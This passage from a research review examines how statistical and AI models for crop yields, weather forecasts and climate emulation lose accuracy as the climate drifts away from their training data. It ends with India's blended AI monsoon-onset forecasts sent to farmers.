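A linear model, by contrast, continues its slope forever. Neural networks are less predictable, because training determines their output only where there are data. Beyond that, the output depends on the network's design. With some designs the predictions continue in a roughly straight line, and with others they level off.

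Reimers, ElGhawi and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Machine Learning Models in Extrapolating to a Changing Climate*, tested this with a known formula for the carbon that plants take up. The formula multiplies sunlight by factors for leaf cover, carbon dioxide, cold, dry air and soil moisture, then adds noise. Only some of these factors stop changing in extreme weather. Each of the four team members built a model without knowing which input was which. One model was linear and the other three were neural networks: a basic one, one with attention, and an LSTM, which carries memory from one time step to the next.

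Their score is a rescaled R², where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than predicting the mean. All four models scored above 0.9 in cross-validation and above 0.7 on continents they had not seen. In a changed climate, three of the four fell below 0.6, an R² of less than 0.33. Models that predicted well in new places therefore did not always predict well in a new climate, even though the formula never changed.

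Most of the models had not learned that some effects level off, so they responded to extreme weather as if it were ordinary weather. The LSTM did best, and Reimers and colleagues point out that its design limits its output, which forces its predictions to level off. That limit happened to suit this problem, but it would have been a disadvantage for a process that kept rising. The designer therefore needs some idea of how the crop responds to heat before choosing a model, and that knowledge has to come from outside the training data.

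### Whether process-based models are the remedy

Process-based models contain such knowledge, so they are the natural remedy for all these failures. They can also show turning points that are absent from past records. *Non-Linear Climate Change Impacts on Crop Yields May Mislead Stakeholders* (Ruane, 2024) reports simulations with 11 crop models in which yields in many maize regions first rise with warming and later fall. An adviser that fitted a line to the rising years would predict further gains just before the losses began.

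But the equations can be wrong or missing, as with flooding and disease in France. *Global gridded crop models underestimate yield losses from climatic extremes* (Auer, De Maeyer et al., 2026) compared 13 process-based models with recorded harvests. Most showed losses from heat and drought, but smaller ones than farmers had suffered. This agrees with *Global gridded crop models underestimate yield responses to droughts and heatwaves* (Heinicke et al., 2022). The models did worse on extreme wetness, underestimating losses in 83% to 95% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 38% to 77% when heat and drought occurred together.

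Researchers often take the median of many crop models' predictions to reduce error. Auer and colleagues found that the median did poorly in extreme conditions. Combining models cancels the errors on which they differ, but in those conditions most of the models were wrong in the same direction.

In rice, one such error comes from underestimating the damage done by days between 30 and 35 °C. *Vulnerability to high temperature shapes global warming impacts on rice yield* (Jian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 214 comparisons between artificially warmed rice and unwarmed rice in the same field. Each extra day between 30 and 35 °C lowered the yield by 0.9%, and each day above 35 °C lowered it by 1.6%. Only three of seven crop models showed a noticeable loss between 30 and 35 °C, and their estimates were just 0.1 to 0.4% a day. Below 30 °C, the models and experiments agreed.

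The models' main fault was in how they simulated grain formation rather than plant growth. Heat during flowering makes pollen sterile, so fewer seeds form, and most of the models have no equation for this. Testing them on ordinary seasons would have missed the problem, because it appears only above a temperature that cool regions seldom reach. When Jian and colleagues corrected the models' response to hot days, the estimated loss of global rice yield from 1 °C of global warming rose from 3.8% to 8.1%.

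This finding also affects the simulated-harvest experiments, because they treat a process-based model's output as the true yields. If heat harms real crops more than simulated ones, regressions that predict twice the simulated losses may be closer to reality than they appear. But that would be luck, because the regressions predicted losses incorrectly for the simulated world that supplied their training data, and nothing ensures that their error will match the crop model's error for another crop or region.

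### Farmers change too

Warming is only one source of drift in a yield record. Farmers also switch varieties, install irrigation and move their sowing dates, so the same weather produces a different harvest than it used to. These changes usually raise yields, and they cause concept drift for any model whose inputs leave them out. Pakistan's national wheat and maize yields rose so steadily between 1990 and 2013 that their correlation with the calendar year was about 0.95. Asif and colleagues attribute this partly to better varieties and practices, which none of their model inputs described. In the forward test, XGBoost without the year as an input predicted falling yields while actual yields rose.

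Projections also differ in whether they account for adaptation. The rice estimate of 8.1% comes from experiments that warm the crop without changing how it is farmed. *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Hultgren et al., 2025) instead estimates losses after farmers have responded. Rice had the smallest decline of six staple crops, according to the South China Morning Post, and Hultgren said it is "more adaptable, so it's more protected". Both estimates can be right. An adviser needs the experimental estimate to judge what will happen if a farm carries on as before, and the estimate with adaptation to predict what farms in general will harvest.

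The two drifts can hide each other. If better seed raises yields each year by as much as warming lowers them, the yield record looks stationary, and the historical average predicts yields well until breeding progress slows or heat damage speeds up. The warming would be visible in the weather inputs throughout, but the harvest record alone would not reveal how much it was reducing yields.

Adaptation also makes places that are hot today a less reliable guide to yields in a hotter future. Farmers in those places have had generations to choose suitable varieties and build irrigation. If a model uses their harvests to predict yields in a cooler district, its forecast will be too high unless farmers there have made the same changes by the time the heat arrives.

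## AI weather models that lean toward the climate of their training years

Yield forecasts depend on weather forecasts, many of which now come from neural networks trained on past weather. On average, these networks often beat the physics-based models that weather services have run for decades. But several have produced temperatures that are slightly too cold, in a pattern that suggests they lean toward the cooler climate of their training years.

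### How old the training data are

Most of these networks train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The Centre combined decades of observations with a physics-based model, which fills in the places and hours without measurements. A network takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state a few hours later, usually six. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average squared error over all the training years. To forecast further ahead, the network uses each prediction as the next input, so a nine-day forecast takes 36 six-hour steps.

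Developers usually start the training data in 1979, at the beginning of the satellite era, and reserve the latest years for testing. NVIDIA's FourCastNet was trained on data from 1979 to 2015, and Huawei's Pangu-Weather on data from 1979 to 2017. The midpoints are 1997 and 1998, so for a forecast made in the early 2020s, the average training example was about 25 years old. By comparison, the harvests in variety A's thirty-year mean are only 15.5 years old on average.

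An AI weather forecast may lag behind the warming less than an average of the training years does, because it starts from today's weather, which already includes the warming. But if the network has learned how temperatures develop in a cooler climate, each step can move the forecast slightly toward that climate, and these shifts add up over many steps.

### Winters that resemble earlier ones

Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, looked for such a lag by comparing daily mean temperatures from FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather with ERA5 over five northern winters, from December 2020 to February 2025. The comparison covered all land except Antarctica and Greenland. They also tested ACE2, a climate emulator, which is a neural network that simulates decades of plausible weather instead of forecasting particular days. ACE2's training data ran from 1940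 to 2022 but left out 1996 to 2010, so they tested it on winters from the omitted years. Its average training year was about 1975.

| Model | Winters tested | Forecast | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | 2020–2025 | 2 days ahead | −0.35 K |
| FourCastNet | 2020–2025 | 9 days ahead | −0.45 K |
| Pangu-Weather | 2020–2025 | 2 days ahead | −0.26 K |
| Pangu-Weather | 2020–2025 | 9 days ahead | −0.07 K |
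| ACE2 | 1996–2010 | Long simulation | −0.35 K |

Landsberg and Barnes then searched ERA5 for the period whose temperatures best matched each model's output. For all three models, that period was 15 to 20 years before the winters in question. In the eastern United States, it was 20 to 25 years before those winters for the weather models and about 30 years before for ACE2.

They also tried a persistence forecast, which repeats today's temperature as the forecast for nine days from now. Its average matched the right period almost perfectly. This is an easy test to pass, because over a 90-day winter the forecast reuses about 90% of the temperatures it is compared with. It would predict any particular day poorly, but the comparison shows that such a forecast can have no lag while a much more skilful one lags by many years.

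The errors in kelvin are firmer evidence than the lag in years. Pangu-Weather's nine-day forecasts were only 0.07 K too cold on average, partly because the forecasts for Asia, unlike those elsewhere, were not too cold. A forecast that is too warm cannot be matched to a later, warmer year because the record contains none, so the matching can err only toward the past. The weather models also started from a US analysis of current conditions rather than from ERA5, and differences between the two could explain some of the error.

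ACE2 provides better evidence of a pull toward the training climate. Its cold bias was largest in the regions that had warmed most. The bias was also larger in winter, which had warmed faster than summer, and on the coldest days, which in much of the Northern Hemisphere had warmed more than the hottest days. ACE2's training data included most of the years from 2011 to 2022, so the model didn't have to extrapolate to a warmer period, but those years were too few to outweigh the 56 years before 1996.

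The two weather models had the opposite pattern. In the nine-day forecasts, FourCastNet was 0.91 K too cold on the hottest tenth of days and about right on the coldest tenth. Pangu-Weather was 0.34 K too cold on the hottest tenth and 0.12 K too warm on the coldest. Landsberg and Barnes suggest that the networks had too few examples of modern heat. Days cold enough to rank in the coldest tenth of recent days were two to three times as common in the training data as days hot enough to rank in the hottest tenth.

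A simpler explanation also fits these numbers. A network that minimises squared error predicts values close to the average when the outcome is uncertain. This damping makes its hot forecasts too cool and its cold forecasts too warm. Suppose FourCastNet is 0.45 K too cold everywhere, and damping makes it another 0.45 K too cold on the hottest days and 0.45 K too warm on the coldest. Its error would then be −0.90 K on the hottest days and zero on the coldest, almost exactly as observed. For Pangu-Weather, a shift of −0.11 K and damping of 0.23 K reproduce the errors at both extremes. The hot-day error may therefore be ordinary damping added to a fairly even lag.

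### Why adding carbon dioxide was not enough

ACE2 receives the carbon dioxide concentration as an input, so in principle it could tell a 1960 atmosphere from a 2005 one. It also receives sea surface temperatures. The trouble is that the two rose together throughout the training data. Suppose air temperature T depends on sea temperature S and on the effect of carbon dioxide C as

$$T = aS + bC$$

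and that S was always close to kC in the training data. Then T is close to (ak + b)C, and the data determine only the sum ak + b. Very different values of a and b fit the past equally well, but they disagree as soon as S and C stop moving together.

*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a version of ACE2 trained on output from SHiELD, a physics-based model. When carbon dioxide was held at its 1979 level and the seas warmed as they really did, the emulator's global temperature rose by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020, because it gave carbon dioxide too much weight and sea surface temperature too little. With seas 4 K warmer and carbon dioxide unchanged, it predicted that the land would cool.

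This explains why the emulator fails on unfamiliar combinations, but it doesn't fully explain the cold winters of 1996 to 2010, when sea temperatures and carbon dioxide rose together as they had in the training data. Another likely reason is that rising carbon dioxide has almost no effect over six hours compared with ordinary weather, so a network trained on short steps gains little accuracy by getting that effect right. Landsberg and Barnes say the mechanism needs more study.

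Using carbon dioxide as an input can also do harm, because it rises steadily and a network can use it to infer the date and memorise when particular events happened, such as major El Niños. The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP), which compares emulators from several groups, barred it as an input for this reason, according to *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026). Using the calendar year as an input to a yield model poses the same risk.

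### Record-breaking weather

A warming climate produces heat that is unprecedented in the training data. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested how well AI models forecast such heat. For each point on a global grid and each calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any 2018 or 2020 value beyond these counted as a record. They did not update the records after 2017, because the models were not retrained either.

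Over land, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Heat records were about five times as common as cold ones, which is a sign of drift. But the counts exaggerate the amount of independent evidence, because one heatwave can break records twice a day at thousands of neighbouring points.

Across all 2020 weather, GraphCast (from Google DeepMind) and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, at most lead times, but Pangu-Weather did not. On record-breaking events alone, HRES beat all three at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage at short lead times. HRES's temperature errors stayed nearly constant however far an event exceeded the previous record, while the AI models' errors grew almost linearly with that margin, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit.

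The AI models forecast temperatures that are too low during record heat and too high during record cold. A lag behind the warming climate would make the forecasts too low in both cases, so most of this error must come from either damping or a failure to extrapolate.

Testing forecasts only on days when a record occurred favors models that predict extremes too often, because their false alarms aren't counted. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. There were far fewer of these cases, but HRES was still more accurate.

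#### Newer models and a fairer comparison

The AI models in that study date from 2023 or earlier. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested two newer ones, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (an operational version of GenCast). Both produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts whose spread indicates the uncertainty. They compared both models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022, again measuring records against the years 1979 to 2017.

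WeatherNext 2 was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble at predicting, three days ahead, whether a record would occur, and WeatherGen was 21% better than the ensemble. These percentages compare Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a record occurred, 0 if not). Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2 also predicted about the right number of records, whereas a model that leaned toward an older climate would have predicted too few.

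Wessel and colleagues argue that the earlier comparison was unfair. A network trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, so damping is expected. HRES computes one possible outcome, which can be as extreme as real weather. Comparing the two on extreme days is therefore a poor way to judge which model contains more information.

This objection explains much of the result, but probably not all of it. If GraphCast had correctly estimated the average from the same starting information as HRES, its squared error would have been smaller than HRES's in any large set of cases chosen by forecast alone. In Zhang and colleagues' set, its error was larger. HRES may have benefited from more detailed starting data, but GraphCast also had an advantage, because the final stage of its training included 2020. Its errors on that year's records therefore can't come purely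 from extrapolation.

The newer result also has weak points, because it covers only one year and depends on which dataset is used to check the forecasts. ECMWF's operational analysis, the main reference, contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Measured against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their advantage and in some comparisons did worse than the physics-based ensemble. Measured against data from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better, with an improvement of 10% for WeatherNext 2 three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

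A model that forecasts extreme heat well can still forecast extreme cold poorly. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) measures how quickly forecast errors grow as an event becomes more extreme. For AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, errors barely grew with the severity of heatwaves, but it was among the worst models in two severe US cold spells. A likely cause is that the training data contain few such outbreaks of Arctic air.

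Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which early AI models predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models did but underestimated the intensity of the strongest storms. Yet GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred in other regions. Similarly, in the simulated maize harvests, data from Missouri could prepare a model for a record summer in Minnesota.

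### Forecasts that start in a warmer world

A more direct test of drift is to start the models in a different climate. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) ran ten-day forecasts with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and an early version of AIFS, starting from every day of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049. The year 1955 was about 1.4 K colder than 2023, and the simulated 2049 was about 1.5 K warmer than 2023 and 2.9 K warmer than before industrialisation.

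The typical error in the simulated 2049 was about the same as in 2023. Storms and pressure systems seem to develop over a few days in much the same way in a warmer climate, so most of what the networks had learned still applied. The final stage of training for AIFS and GraphCast used data from the family of physics-based models that produced the 2049 simulation, which may have helped them somewhat.

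But the forecasts also drifted. AIFS had no clear bias in 2023, yet in 2049 it cooled by 0.04 K per day, or 0.4 K over ten days. In 1955, AIFS and GraphCast both warmed by 0.3 K over ten days. A fixed bias would have had the same sign in 1955 and 2049, so the reversal is strong evidence that the forecasts drift toward the training climate. Pangu-Weather cooled by 0.03 K per day in 1955 and 2023 and by 0.07 K per day in 2049. Part of its cold bias is therefore fixed, and that part probably also contributed to its errors in Landsberg and Barnes's test.

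GraphCast's global average temperature for 2049 looked almost exactly right, but only because its forecasts were too cold over land and too warm over the tropical oceans, and the errors nearly cancelled out. A farm relying on these forecasts would get temperatures that were too cold, even though the global average looked accurate.

Average scores can hide a bias like this because bias and noise add as squares, as in the forecasts for variety A. If a ten-day forecast is typically off by 3 K and has a bias of 0.4 K, removing the bias lowers the typical error only to 2.97 K, or about 1%. A developer comparing models by typical error would hardly notice the difference. The bias matters more to a farm that acts when the forecast passes a heat threshold. On days that just reach the threshold, an unbiased forecast gives a warning half the time, and this one does so about 45% of the time.

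The pull toward the training climate varies with the type of network. In *Architectural Sensitivity of AI Weather Prediction Models*, Amiramjadi, Roth and Nowack (2026) repeated the experiment with four models. Among the most stable were AIFS and NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations for large-scale air movement with a neural network for the rest. GraphCast again cooled toward its training climate, mainly over northern land in summer. GenCast instead became too warm over the southern oceans, so users can't assume that every model will err toward the past. In its forecasts for 2049, GenCast had lost almost all its skill by day ten. An operational version of GenCast did well on the record extremes of 2022, so success with today's extremes does not ensure success in a much warmer climate.

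### Emulators over warmer seas

Climate emulators simulate decades, so small errors have far more time to matter. The AIMIP emulators were trained on data from 1979 to 2014, then used observed sea temperatures to simulate the atmosphere up to 2024. According to Henn and colleagues, they reproduced the historical climate as well as a conventional model, but some underestimated the warming trend. The project also included simulations with the whole ocean surface 2 K and 4 K warmer, in which the emulators' results diverged.

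Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026) report in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* that the emulators generally warmed too little in the 2 K case and did not reproduce the well-known tendency of land to warm more than the sea. Two of them, a later version of ACE2 and NVIDIA's cBottle, cooled much of the land.

They also measured how much five of the emulators disagreed with one another. Disagreement could serve as a warning, since models often diverge outside their training range. For monthly land temperature, the variance between models was 0.73 K² in the training years and 1.42 K² with warmer seas. But in the test years from 2015 to 2024 it was 0.69 K², no higher than in training. A user watching for disagreement in that decade would have had no sign that the climate was moving away from the training data.

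Agreement between emulators is also weak evidence that they are right. In the training years, the variance between five physics-based models was 2.18 K², three times the variance between the emulators. The emulators probably agreed more because they had all trained on ERA5. But the physics-based models had larger average biases than the emulators, and their range of outcomes was too wide compared with ERA5.

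Testing a model on a uniformly warmer ocean is artificial. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, propose training on winter and testing on summer instead. To check whether results on this test predict performance under climate change, they trained up to 200 small networks per region to estimate rainfall, once with the seasonal split and once with 1979–1988 for training and 2019–2025 for testing. In three of four regions, the networks that did better across seasons also did better across the decades. The method needs no simulation of the future, so anyone with a few years of data can try it.

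Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, trained three emulators on simulations of 1850 to 2014 and tested them on possible futures up to 2100. Errors for rainfall rose by up to 8.44%, while for temperature two of the three emulators became slightly more accurate. These results are only weakly reassuring, because models that fit the past poorly have less accuracy to lose, and these emulators' errors were about three to five times those of the best existing emulators even on historical data.

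### Remedies and how well they work

The most successful remedy so far is to add simulated warm climates to the training data. Clark and colleagues ran SHiELD nine times for five years each, warming the seas by 1 K per year and resetting the carbon dioxide concentration to a random level every 30 days so that the two inputs were not correlated. They mixed 30 years of this output with 30 years of simulated recent history and 30 years of stable climates with one, two and four times the recent carbon dioxide concentration.

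With seas 4 K warmer, the new emulator's predicted warming differed from SHiELD's by only 0.22 K in a typical place. An emulator trained on the same amount of data without the random carbon dioxide levels did clearly worse. Forcing the emulator to conserve energy, a common suggestion, made little difference in this test. The new emulator was roughly unbiased for 2012 to 2020, although its historical training data ended in 2008. However, it learned to imitate SHiELD, including any errors in how SHiELD responds to warming. Nobody can generate real observations in which sea temperature and carbon dioxide vary independently, so it is unclear how a model trained on observations could get the same benefit.

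A second approach is to choose inputs whose range changes little as the climate warms. Relative humidity, for example, stays roughly between 0 and 100% in any climate, while the amount of water vapour in the air keeps rising. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues cite earlier work in which such inputs made emulators more robust. Their own variation splits the task by physical conditions. For sunlight and heat radiation at the ground, they trained separate networks for clear and cloudy skies and gave each only the relevant inputs. This reduced the loss of accuracy in unfamiliar seasons. A simple physical formula with 38 adjustable numbers lost even less accuracy in those seasons, but it was much less accurate in the season used for fitting. Splitting the task also requires knowing beforehand which conditions matter.

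Combining a neural network with physics does not always protect the learned part from errors in conditions unlike its training data. NeuralGCM was stable in the simulated 2049. But Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also tested networks designed to replace only the small-scale processes in a physics-based model, such as clouds. Those networks' errors grew steadily as the season moved away from the one used for training.

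Forecasters can also correct a model using its recent errors. Wessel and colleagues used forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to correct ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In 2022, the correction cut the share of heat records that exceeded every forecast in the ensemble from 39–45% to 9–16%, although the corrected ensemble then predicted too many records. The same method should work on a steady cold bias in an AI model. Weather forecasters learn the true temperature at thousands of places within days, so they can estimate the bias from a short recent period without much noise, whereas the adviser gets one harvest a year. But the bias differs by region, season and temperature, and estimating a separate correction for each leaves less data per correction.

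Weather services can run both AI and physics-based models. KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology about Zhang and colleagues' study, recommends this for high-risk uses. The newer AI models weaken the claim that physics-based models forecast extreme heat better, but physics-based models are still worth keeping. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models tended to make errors on the same events, so a second AI model is a poor check on the first. These shared errors also limit what forecasters can gain by blending models, as they have done for Indian farmers. If an AI model repeatedly forecasts cooler hot days than a physics-based model does, its users have a reason to check for lag before the next heatwave.

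## Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted 38 million farmers in 13 states forecasts of when the monsoon rains would start in their area. The forecasts blended two AI weather models with a rainfall record that goes back to 1901. The designers took unusual care not to mislead farmers, but the statistical part of the blend gives the 1901 monsoon the same weight as last year's.

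### When to sow

Much of Indian farming depends on a single rainy season of about four months. Farmers who sow late waste part of the season, but those who sow at the first rain risk a false start, in which a wet spell gives way to a long dry one. Sowing too early can kill seedlings, force a second sowing and waste time, according to Arun Shanker, a plant physiologist at India's Central Research Institute for Dryland Agriculture, in *India’s AI monsoon predictions ‘inspire investment’* (2025). The date farmers expect the rain to start also affects which crop they plant, how much land they sow and whether they look for work in a city instead. By the time it starts, it can be too late to change these plans.

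Farmers had little advance information about when the rains would reach them. The India Meteorological Department (IMD) forecasts the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at the country's southern tip, weeks ahead. But *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026), the main account of the blended system, reports that this date has little correlation with the start of the rains elsewhere. The IMD's forecasts of the monsoon's progress inland covered only one to three days. Farmers do respond to earlier warnings. Precision Development's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* describes farmers who cultivated less land after learning that the season would be shorter than they expected.

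To exclude false starts, the system defines onset as the first day of a five-day wet spell that brings at least the usual rainfall for such a spell in that area, provided that no ten-day stretch in the next 30 days has less than 5 mm. Onset must also come after the monsoon reaches Kerala, because farmers in focus groups generally did not regard rain in April or May as part of the monsoon.

### Updating on rain that has not come

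Forecasters usually measure a monsoon forecast against the historical distribution of onset dates, which stays the same all season. By late June, this distribution poorly describes what a farmer believes. If the rains usually start on 15 June and have not come by the 30th, the farmer can see that they are late, but the distribution still implies that they probably started two weeks ago.

Aitken and colleagues therefore built what they call an evolving-expectations model. For each square of a grid with cells about 200 km wide, they collect the onset date of every past year. They replace each date with a narrow bell curve and average the curves, which gives a smooth probability for every date. Then, each time they issue a forecast, they discard the dates that have already passed without onset and scale up the rest so that the probabilities again add up to one:

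$$P(\text{onset in week } w \mid \text{none by day } t) = \frac{P(\text{onset in week } w)}{P(\text{onset after day } t)}$$

In one area at about 18°N, the historical chance that the monsoon starts in the week after 26 June is 9%. If the rains have not come by 26 June, that chance rises to 42%. Dividing 9 by 42 gives the share of years in which the rains start after 26 June, about one in five. The updated chance is higher because it excludes all the years in which the rains come earlier.

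### Adding the AI models

Neither of the two AI models, AIFS and NeuralGCM, can forecast onset directly, because confirming an onset 15 days from now would require a skilful rainfall forecast for the next 45 days. They can forecast wet spells, but a wet spell in early June may be a false start. The models are also overconfident. In *Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon onset prediction*, Gupta, Aitken and colleagues (2026) tested six AI models and a physics-based one on false starts. Single forecasts were good up to ten days ahead and weaker after that. Ensembles kept some skill for 30 days, but false starts happened less often than the ensembles' highest probabilities implied.

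The blend uses multinomial logistic regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two outcomes. Here the outcomes are onset in week 1, 2, 3 or 4, or later. In outline,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{week } j)}{P(\text{later})} = a_j + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\left(b_{jk}E_k + c_{jk}R_k + d_{jk}E_kR_k + \dots\right)$$

where E is the evolving-expectations probability for week k, converted to log odds, and R is the amount by which an AI model's wettest five-day spell in that week exceeds the local threshold. Each AI model has its own R, and the remaining terms include its driest ten days.

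Each week has its own coefficients, so the weights change with lead time. A forecast of rain for next week can count for more than the historical dates, and a forecast for four weeks ahead can count for less. The product term lets the blend give less weight to a predicted wet spell at a time of year when such spells are usually false starts. This flexibility requires many coefficients. The full model has 148, fitted to data from only 25 monsoon seasons, although each season supplies many forecasts in 32 grid cells.

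### How accurate the blend has been

Aitken and colleagues predicted each year from 2000 to 2024 with a blend fitted to the other years. Over all four weeks, the blend's Brier score was 5 to 10% better than that of the fixed historical distribution. Its ranked probability score, which penalises a one-week miss less than a three-week miss, was 20 to 25% better.

At a lead time of one week, the blend's Brier score was at least 25% better than the fixed distribution's. About ten percentage points of this improvement came from updating on the absence of rain, which requires no AI. The blend was about 15% better than the evolving-expectations model at one week, and this advantage shrank but stayed positive out to four weeks. The blend also beat every fixed-weight average of its components, even when the researchers chose the weights with hindsight.

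They then applied the blend to the years 1965 to 1978. The improvements were smaller, and the advantage over the evolving-expectations model lasted three weeks instead of four. Part of the decline may come from the poorer atmospheric data available before satellites.

In 2025 the monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks from 29 May. Its early arrival led most people to expect early rain in their own area, according to the University of Chicago, whose researchers led the evaluation of the models. In forecasts that started on 20 May, both AI models had predicted the pause. The blend's Brier score was about 20% better than that of the fixed historical distribution, more than twice the usual improvement. The improvement looks large because the historical distribution did so badly, while the blend was only about as accurate as in a typical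 year.

The 2025 result is the only forward test. It is clean because the team archived the forecasts as it made them, but it is small. The monsoon had passed four of the 32 grid cells before the messages began. In seven of the other 28, the rains met the definition of onset before the first message went out. That leaves at most 21 cells to score, all from the same season.

### What to send and what to withhold

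Some farmers weigh a forecast against what they already know, but others take it at face value. A forecast that is worse than their own judgement harms this second group, even if it contains new information. Aitken and colleagues therefore adopted a rule that nobody should send a forecast unless it is more accurate than the evolving-expectations model, which approximates what farmers already know. They prove that trusting a forecast leaves no farmer worse off on average if the forecast is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the events occur, and includes everything the farmer assumes it includes.

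The choice of baseline determined which forecasts the ministry could send. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) measured models against a fixed baseline of historical onset dates, and NeuralGCM had a positive Brier skill score over lead times of 1 to 30 days. Against the evolving-expectations model, the AI models on their own were not good enough beyond one week, so the ministry sent only the blend. The team also left out areas where dry spells had often followed onset. This avoided some bad forecasts, but some of the farmers most exposed to false starts got no forecast.

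The other cautious choice was to forecast probabilities and leave the decision to the farmer. Suppose that sowing now instead of waiting gains G if the rains continue and loses L if they fail, and that they fail with probability p. Sowing now is better on average if

$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

A farmer who would lose three times as much as he could gain by sowing should wait if the chance of a false start is above 25%, while one whose possible gain and loss are equal should sow if it is below 50%. No single instruction suits both when the chance is 30%, because the first farmer should wait and the second should sow. The forecaster doesn't know how much each farmer could gain or lose. Aitken and colleagues prove that calibrated probabilities are at least as useful to every farmer as any yes-or-no message derived from them.

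The messages were less detailed than the blend's output. They gave only the most likely two-week period, or a single week if its probability was above 65%. The team's own theory implies that some farmers could have used the omitted information, but the messages also had to be easy to understand, and the team tested the wording with farmers.

Caution of this kind is hard to evaluate from farm incomes. In an example from Aitken and colleagues, a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, and can buy insurance that changes these amounts to 81 and 16. Droughts come one year in ten. Without forecasts, the farmer earns the most on average, 90, by staying uninsured. If a forecast identifies the one year in five in which the risk is 50%, and the farmer insures only then, average income falls slightly, to 89.7, but a farmer who dislikes risk is better off. Aitken and colleagues therefore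 propose to judge forecasts by whether farmers change their decisions. This measure depends on the forecasts being calibrated, because farmers will also act on a bad forecast if they trust it. The economist Michael Kremer, one of the team, has estimated that the programme likely generates more than $100 for farmers per dollar spent, but he did so before the researchers had surveyed farmers about how they used the messages.

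### Exposure to drift

The evolving-expectations model updates within a season but has no term for a trend from one year to the next. The other parts of the system also rely on old data, but in different ways.

| Part of the system | Years of data | Average age in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Historical onset dates | 1901–2024 | 62.5 years |
| Weights of the blend | 2000–2024 | 13 years |
| AIFS, main training data | 1979–2022 | 24.5 years |
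| NeuralGCM training data | 2001–2018 | 15.5 years |
| Sea temperatures given to NeuralGCM | 1979–2017 | 27 years |

If onset were moving later by one day per decade, the historical dates would be about six days too early on average, nearly a full forecast week. The blend could correct most of this error by shifting the probabilities, because its regression weights are fitted to 2000 to 2024, when onset would have been about five days later than the long-term average. A lag of a little over one day would remain, and cross-validation would not detect it, as with the yield models.

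The blend stayed well calibrated when tested on 1965 to 1978, across a gap of about 40 years, so the relation between its inputs and monsoon onset seems to have changed little. But the historical dates used in that test came from both earlier and later years, so the test can't measure how far those dates lag in a real forecast.

Aitken and colleagues also tried shorter rainfall histories to see whether the method would work in countries with fewer records. The evolving-expectations model got worse, but the blend hardly did. Using just recent decades would therefore probably lower accuracy only slightly, and it would reduce the lag if onset dates are drifting.

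Drift would also weaken the rule about withholding forecasts. Farmers who judge by the last ten monsoons may predict more accurately than a model that averages 124 monsoons, so a forecast could beat the model and still be worse than the farmers' own judgement. The team applied the rule to average past accuracy, so the rule would not stop a forecast in a year unlike the earlier ones.

The models' handling of sea temperature is a weakness separate from any bias toward the climate of their training years. Current sea temperatures were not available in time for operational forecasts, so Masiwal and colleagues gave NeuralGCM the 1979–2017 average for each day of the year. AIFS doesn't use sea temperature at all. Both models can pick up the influence of current ocean conditions only through the state of the atmosphere at the start of the forecast, so they may miss changes that a warmer ocean or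 an El Niño causes over the following weeks.

### The 2026 season and the agronomists' objections

El Niño was developing in 2026, which made the season a useful test. In May the IMD launched its own system, which combines AI with physics-based models to forecast onset every week for 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts), according to *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026). Outlook Business gives the system's error margin as about four days. The IMD's older forecast for Kerala has the same margin, but the monsoon's onset there fell about five days outside it. This was the forecast's second miss in 21 years, according to The Asian Age's *Monsoon* (2026). A 90% range would miss about that often, so this miss is not evidence of drift.

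The monsoon then stalled in June, with rainfall in central India 62% below normal, according to *India's monsoon has hit a pause* (Sangomla, 2026). By early December, no one appeared to have published scores for either AI system's 2026 onset forecasts.

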